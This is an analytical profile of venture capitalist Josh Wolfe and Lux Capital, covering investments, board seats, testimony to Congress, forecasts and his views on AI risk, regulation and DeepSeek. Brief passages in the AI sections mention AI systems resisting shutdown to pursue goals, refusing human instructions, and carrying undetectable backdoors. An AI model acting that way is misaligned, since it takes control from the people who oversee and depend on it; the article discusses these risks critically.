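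Lux Labs existed in some form before its launch. When Lux announced its eighth fund, it described Lux Labs as an "internal" programme and said it was adding dedicated staff. The firm also counts Kurion as a Lux Labs company, though Veolia bought Kurion eight years before the launch.

In 2025, after the US government cut research funding, Lux pledged at least $100 million for science. It also set up a helpline for scientists who had lost their grants, which Wolfe discussed on a Barron's podcast, *A Venture Capitalist on Investing in Science, China, and More*. The pledge is generous for a firm of this size but tiny compared with public funding. The National Institutes of Health alone spends more than $40 billion a year. It is unclear how much of the money Lux has paid out, or how much would go into companies in which Lux takes a stake. Such investment might help a scientist with a promising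 drug, but research without commercial prospects, such as the study of beetle evolution, would need grants.

### AI, defence and who led the deals

Most of Lux's companies come from outside founders. Wolfe first asks whether a technology works, he said in Marinova (2018), *Why This VC Is Pouring Millions Into Startups Building 'a Sci-Fi Future'*. He looks for peer-reviewed results and asks other scientists and founders he has backed to raise doubts. He says the best candidates don't get defensive, admit that the company will probably fail, and name what they must solve in the first six months.

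Lux's best-known defence holding is Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. In AI, the firm owns stakes in Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Physical Intelligence, which develops models that control robots. It has also backed Sakana, a research company in Tokyo, and Together, which rents out computing power for training and running AI models.

Lux's page on Wolfe calls the firm "the first investor" in all of these, which is probably too strong. When Lux announced its eighth fund, it said only that it had backed Hugging Face and some others since their "earliest seed or Series A rounds", and a Series A normally comes after seed funding. Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) says that Lux wrote "some of the first checks" to Anduril, which is safer wording.

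Wolfe's own role in Lux's investments is clearer in defence than in AI. BCA Research's biography says he helped lead the firm's investments in Anduril and in Hadrian, which makes precision parts for aerospace. It also names Echodyne (radar), Planet (satellite images), Resilience (drug manufacturing) and Osmo. A 2023 biography from SXSW, the Texas festival, adds Clarifai, an AI company that specialised in recognising images. Neither biography mentions Hugging Face, Physical Intelligence, Sakana or Together. Any of Lux's ten other investing partners may have led those deals, so they are best described as the firm's investments.

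The same problem affects the claim on Lux's page that Wolfe "has co-founded over 20 Lux companies from scratch". Garfinkle gives the same number but credits the firm, writing that Lux "has helped start from scratch more than 20 companies". Her version is safer. Both can be right only if Wolfe co-founded nearly every company Lux has started, and "co-founded" is a loose word here. Garfinkle names Wasik and Castel as Variant's co-founders, with "critical involvement from Lux".

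### Boards, the Santa Fe Institute and Coney Island Prep

There is firm recent evidence for only one of Wolfe's company board seats, at Eikon Therapeutics, a drug developer that follows single molecules inside living cells. Eikon's *Our Leadership* lists him on the board, as does a February 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, reproduced by PortfolioSavvy (2026). Eikon had just gone public at $18 a share. The shares closed at $15 on the first day, which valued the company at about $810 million, according to Bloomberg's *Merck Veteran-Led Eikon Drops After $381 Million Upsized IPO* (2026). Three Lux funds held almost 6 million shares, about 11 per cent of the company, worth some $90 million at the closing price, and Wolfe sits on boards like this one partly to look after the funds' money.

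BCA Research has the fullest list of Wolfe's other seats, but parts of its biography are old. It still lists him as the editor of the Forbes/Wolfe newsletter and a "term member" of the Council on Foreign Relations, a five-year membership for people in their thirties. The older seats below come from SXSW and from an undated biography at SALT, an investment conference.

| Company | Business | Wolfe's seat |
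|---|---|---|
| Eikon Therapeutics | Drug discovery | Current in 2026 |
| Aera Therapeutics | Delivering gene therapies | Probably current |
| Cajal Neuroscience | Drugs for brain disease | Probably current |
| Impulse Labs | Stoves with built-in batteries | Probably current |
| Kallyope | Drugs based on links between gut and brain | Probably current |
| Osmo | Digitising smell | Probably current |
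| Variant Bio | Drugs based on unusual genetic traits | Probably current |
| Kymeta | Satellite antennas | Uncertain; on both old and newer lists |
| Shapeways, Strateos, Varda, CTRL-labs | 3D printing, laboratory automation, manufacturing in space, reading nerve signals | Probably past; missing from BCA Research's list |
| Kurion | Nuclear waste | Past; he left after the 2016 sale |
| Lux Research | Technology research | Past; new owner since 2017 |

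Outside business, Wolfe is a trustee of the Santa Fe Institute. He also co-founded Coney Island Prep, a charter school (publicly funded but independently run) in the neighbourhood where he grew up. BCA Research calls him the school's chairman, but Lux's current page uses the past tense, "co-founded and chaired", which suggests that he has stepped down.

### His title

Lux's page now lists Wolfe as "Partner and Co-Founder". Most other sources list him as managing partner, including the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023 and Eikon Therapeutics in a February 2025 announcement. Wolfe told the committee that he was "co-founder and managing director", according to the text of his remarks in Lux Capital's *Never again*. By June 2026, *Fortune* was using "cofounder" in the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions*,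 though the caption of an old photograph still used "managing partner".

Wolfe's new title, "co-founder and partner", does not look like a demotion. Hébert has the same one, and Lux now calls even its heads of legal and accounting "partner". "Managing partner" is still a fair description of Wolfe's job, because the Eikon filing lists him and Hébert as the sole managers of the entities that control the three Lux funds holding Eikon shares.

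## What does Wolfe say in public, and what does he say about AI?

Wolfe has had an audience for his opinions since his Forbes newsletter on nanotechnology. His main outlet now is the letter that Lux sends its limited partners every quarter, about markets, venture capital and science. He writes it and then talks it over on the firm's podcast with the host, Danny Crichton. One such episode, Lux Capital's *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*, is about a letter built on four Greek myths. He also appears on Bloomberg Television, gives long podcast interviews and speaks at conferences. On X, formerly Twitter, he argues about Israel, US politics and defence as well as technology. (He has told Crichton that anyone who spends a lot of time there, as they both do, comes away thinking that everybody hates each other.)

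The letters are the best guide to what he thinks, because he has time to choose his words. But he writes them for people whose money he manages, and he often uses Lux's own companies as examples.

### Imagining failure

Wolfe likes to say that "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure". He picks an unlikely but very damaging outcome and works out how it could happen. This is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but it makes his record hard to score, because he describes what could happen without predicting that it will.

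Celarier opened her January 2022 profile with the "dystopian vision" that Wolfe had written for the coming year, in the middle of Lux's boom. His pessimism was justified, as Russia invaded Ukraine that February and the Nasdaq fell by about a third over the year. He deserves credit for more than general pessimism only if he had events like these in mind.

In June 2026 Wolfe gave Garfinkle one forecast and two scenarios for the period through 2027. He forecast that Warren Buffett, then 95, would die around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. This is bolder than it sounds, because an American man of that age has only about a one in four chance of dying within a year.

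He also imagined a crisis in the Nasdaq. Index funds buy shares in proportion to the size of each company, so much of savers' money goes to the largest technology companies, whatever their prospects. Wolfe thinks those companies are more fragile than they look. If they dragged the index down by 10 to 15 per cent, value investors, who buy shares that trade for less than the business seems to be worth, might suddenly do much better than everyone else. He called this a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome" but did not give a probability. A fall of that size is fairly ordinary, and the Nasdaq fell further in the spring of 2025, so the unlikely part must be the panic and the return to value investing. Wolfe said the idea was not self-serving for a venture investor, which is fair, but his wife, Lauren Taylor Wolfe, was among the value investors he thought might benefit.

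The other scenario starts with the war in Iran. Fertiliser runs short, a food crisis follows in somewhere like Bulgaria or Macedonia, migration adds to the strain, the EU's economy and currency sink, and far-right strongmen benefit from the panic. He put this at 10 per cent, "which is still maybe high". It probably is high if it covers the whole sequence, because each of the five steps would need a chance of about 63 per cent on average, given the steps before it. If he meant only the food crisis, 10 per cent is easier to defend. He says he hoped the intelligence professionals he described the scenario to would refute it, but that they didn't.

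It is too early to score either scenario, and even in 2028 we will probably learn little about his judgment from the result. Suppose one analyst gives an event a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 1 per cent, and it doesn't happen. If we trusted them equally before, the odds in favour of the first analyst drop only from 1:1 to 10:11. We would need dozens of scenarios, with odds stated in advance, to tell whether Wolfe is good at forecasting.

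Some claims in his letter of early 2025, Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2024 Report* (2025), are easier to check. He suggested that Donald Trump's complaints about Jerome Powell might lead to Kevin Warsh replacing Powell at the Federal Reserve, and Trump nominated Warsh a year later. He also expected 30 to 50 per cent of venture firms to leave the market, but he gave no deadline, so that estimate is hard to prove wrong. By January 2026 he was predicting that 90 per cent of small funds with nothing to set them apart would go extinct, according to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Lux Capital's $1.5B fund, the bifurcation of venture* (2026), a summary of an interview on a technology talk show. Lux had just closed its largest fund when he gave the interview, and he expected the firm to survive the shake-out.

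### What he asked Congress to do

Wolfe testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 26 July 2023, mostly about science and money (transcript in *Commanding Heights*, 2023). He asked for long-term research funding, saying that none of Lux's companies would exist without decades of basic science and that private investors won't pay for research with no product in view. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, pointed out that Wolfe was a Republican witness and asked whether he would support a $3.8 billion cut to the National Institutes of Health. "I would not cut," Wolfe said, adding that more of the money should go to young scientists. He recalled that George W. Bush had invited him to the Oval Office for the signing of the nanotechnology funding law.

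Andy Barr, a Republican, worried that public money would crowd out private capital. Wolfe agreed that capital markets should be as free as possible, but maintained that the government must pay for undirected research. Lux stands to gain from that, since it builds companies on the results, but his argument is still good because a discovery that anyone can use earns little for whoever paid for it. Lux's $100 million pledge is no substitute for government funding. The money came out of its existing funds, as Axios' *Venture capital firm seeks to offset some Trump research cuts* (2025) reported, and could go to a new start-up or to research that a Lux company sponsors, licenses or acquires.

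Wolfe wanted to give a green card to every graduate with a serious advanced degree, on condition that they stay for a time. His example was Morris Chang, who spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before founding the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan. Wolfe said Chang felt he had hit a "bamboo ceiling". Khanna, who had met Chang, said instead that Texas Instruments didn't want to do the manufacturing. If Khanna is right, a visa policy would not have kept TSMC in Texas.

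Wolfe also said that Chinese companies helping to develop technology for the army should have no access to American capital. He excused investors who had gone into China a decade earlier because they believed growth would bring freedom, but he called any new investment there "a massive mistake".

He said very little about AI. He listed it among the technologies Lux funds, and later complained that everyone was discussing AI, biotechnology and quantum computing while neglecting nuclear power. He said China could build reactors for about $2 billion a gigawatt, compared with nearly $12 billion at a new plant in Georgia, and would use exports to make poorer countries dependent on it. Another witness, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, raised catastrophic risks from AI, including biological incidents and AI-enabled warfare getting out of control. Nobody asked Wolfe about these risks,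 and he didn't bring them up. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Witness Testimony* (2023) lists his written statement. In the passage that Representative Andy Kim read aloud from it, which is also about science funding, Wolfe asks Congress to quiet "the shifting winds" of annual budgets.

### AI catastrophe and regulation

Wolfe's fullest statement on AI risk came four months later, in Lux Capital's podcast *Techno-Pragmatism*. He and Crichton recorded it on 30 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Wolfe rejected both people who wanted to slow AI down and the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who wanted to build it as fast as possible. He thought the accelerationists ignored the human consequences of technology, and that part of the movement's appeal was feeling part of a tribe.

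On extinction, however, he put himself "at the moment" in the camp of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, against "peril prognosticators" such as the physicist Max Tegmark. He argued that machines, unlike people, don't like to dominate one another, because "we program them to decide what incentives they're seeking".

That is the weakest step in his argument. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast with the safety researchers Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, gives the usual reply that today's systems are "grown not built". Developers choose the data and the rewards, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody writes its aims in line by line. A system also doesn't need to love power to cause trouble, because being switched off or running short of resources will usually get in the way of any goal it is pursuing. Wolfe could make the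 weaker claim that training will reliably produce obedient systems. This may be true, but it is what the two sides disagree about, and he offered no evidence for it.

The danger Wolfe did take seriously was "denial", in which people hand control of something important to a machine that then refuses their instructions. They would be stuck if one company owned the only good system, but they could switch if there were many, including open ones that anyone can download. He said that when ChatGPT refuses, he can try Anthropic's model and then Musk's Grok.

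This works just as well for a dangerous request as for a harmless one. Crichton asked what would happen if someone used an open model to print Ebola at home. Wolfe called this a "low probability, super high consequence event". He answered that if some people can make a virus, others can make the vaccine, and that holding AI back would mean losing lives that new treatments for cancer or Alzheimer's might save. He pointed out that scientists had designed a COVID vaccine within weeks, or arguably days.

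Delay does real harm, and people who want to slow AI down should take that into account. But the COVID example is less reassuring than Wolfe suggests. Mass vaccination began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died. Wolfe conceded that distributing the vaccine took longer than designing it, and he said later in the same conversation that software cannot get a drug past clinical trials. Farnam Street's show notes for a long podcast interview with him about AI list the speed of biological processes among AI's current bottlenecks. That bottleneck would slow a defender, who has to test a vaccine and make billions of doses, much more than an attacker, who needs only one virus to work.

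Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is. In The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described losing sleep over a lethal pathogen engineered by AI, while LeCun considers talk of existential risk ridiculous. Neither was responding to Wolfe. Wolfe's reply to Crichton would be adequate if the chance of an attack were tiny, but he didn't say how small he thought it was.

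Wolfe also told Crichton, "We do not want to see regulation of AI systems done by government." He wants companies to regulate themselves, as he thinks they did in search and software. By the time the Justice Department comes after a monopolist, he says, a competitor is already waiting to replace it. He would rely on criticism and error correction, as scientists do when they find mistakes in one another's work. Competition may well deal with a monopoly, but it gives a company much less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, and error correction doesn't help if the first error kills a great many people. Gorman's call for international rules on AI weapons and biological incidents addresses those cases better, although William Evanina, a former counter-intelligence chief who testified alongside her and Wolfe, thought it naive to expect China to agree to any.

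Wolfe has said little about how developers should test powerful models, or what he would do if one escaped control. He has estimated the odds of a European food crisis but apparently not of an AI catastrophe. According to a blurb for the Farnam Street interview on Mofibo, an audiobook service, the greatest risk "isn't AI itself" but our ability to tell truth from noise. That fits what he told Crichton in 2023, when he still called his view provisional.

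### DeepSeek and open models

On 31 January 2025, Wolfe told Bloomberg Television that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was a "grave national security threat" and a wake-up call. DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download and that seemed to have cost far less than its American rivals. "We need to do something," Wolfe said, as Bloomberg's *Venture Capitalist Wolfe Calls for More Investment to Combat DeepSeek ‘Threat’* (2025) reported. He made a similar case at the Hill and Valley event, where he also discussed chip export controls and research funding, according to the company blog TIMEWELL.

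Other people were calmer. Fortune (2025) reported that Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm Ark, welcomed the competition because it would lower costs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, was "not a unique breakthrough", though Newcomer noted that one would expect a rival to play it down. Tim Fist told the House science committee that Chinese models used only in chatbots were probably not an acute threat to national security. He worried more about hidden backdoors, which nobody can reliably detect. So Wolfe's word "grave" is too strong for chatbots but may be about right for models that run important systems.

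In his letter from about the same time, Wolfe treated DeepSeek partly as good news, because he thought it had shown that cheap open models could copy what the big laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on. (He also wrote that R1 had set off the largest one-day market loss in history, but that record was for a single company, Nvidia. Fortune put the Nasdaq 100's fall at 3 per cent, its worst day since December.) He wanted America to pursue "offensive openness" by attracting the best scientists, keeping software open, and spreading computing power beyond a few giant data centres. Open models let millions of people experiment, and he expected up to half of all AI inference (the running of finished models) to move onto people's own devices within a few years.

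The obvious objection to an open American model is that China can use it too. A congressman raised a similar point with Wolfe about published research in 2023, and Wolfe could only say that science needs criticism and that patents probably need a closer look. But Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Is Overhyped but Reminds US to Prioritize AI Investment* argues that American developers can likewise use DeepSeek's innovations to improve their own models. That argument supports Wolfe's case for openness better than his talk of a grave threat does.

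Lux has a financial interest in this argument. In the letter, Wolfe called Hugging Face and Together, two of its holdings, the "dominant leaders" of open-source AI, and praised Sakana for avoiding the huge spending of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alarm about China also helps Anduril. These interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't make the claims false, and he may have invested because he already believed the argument.

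Wolfe's predictions have had mixed results so far. Open models have stayed close to closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That model was Chinese, though, and the best American one was about six months behind. Wolfe did worse on Anthropic. He wrote that its reliance on Amazon for computing "sets the stage for eventual absorption", but it went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. He also wrote that the winners would not be those who train the biggest models. Investors evidently disagreed, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading.

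### Start-up staff, Nvidia and Israel

In September 2025, Wolfe discussed the AI boom's effect on start-ups on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in an interview titled *Josh Wolfe on AI and the Breaking of Silicon Valley's Social Contract*. People who join a start-up usually take part of their pay in shares, and they expect to be paid out alongside the founders if a larger company buys it. In some recent AI deals, the larger company has hired the best people and left the start-up behind. The remaining staff and the venture investors may then own shares in a business that has lost its leaders. Wolfe is a venture investor himself, but the complaint doesn't depend on that. If early employees stop trusting that they will share in a sale, they will want more cash, and start-ups have little of it. On the other hand, the departing engineers are free to work where they like, and the larger company can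 compensate everyone by paying enough for a licence to the technology. Whether a deal breaks the social contract therefore depends on its terms.

He also thought Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, might have peaked. If he meant the business, he was wrong or too early. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

Late that September he and other technology investors met Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to discuss how AI could strengthen the country's military and economy. The meeting was private, and it is unclear what Wolfe said. Lux has a large interest in the subject, since aerospace and defence made up a third of the firm's activity by January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's summary. Wolfe has often explained why democracies should have the better weapons, but he has said much less about which decisions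 he would leave to the AI inside them.
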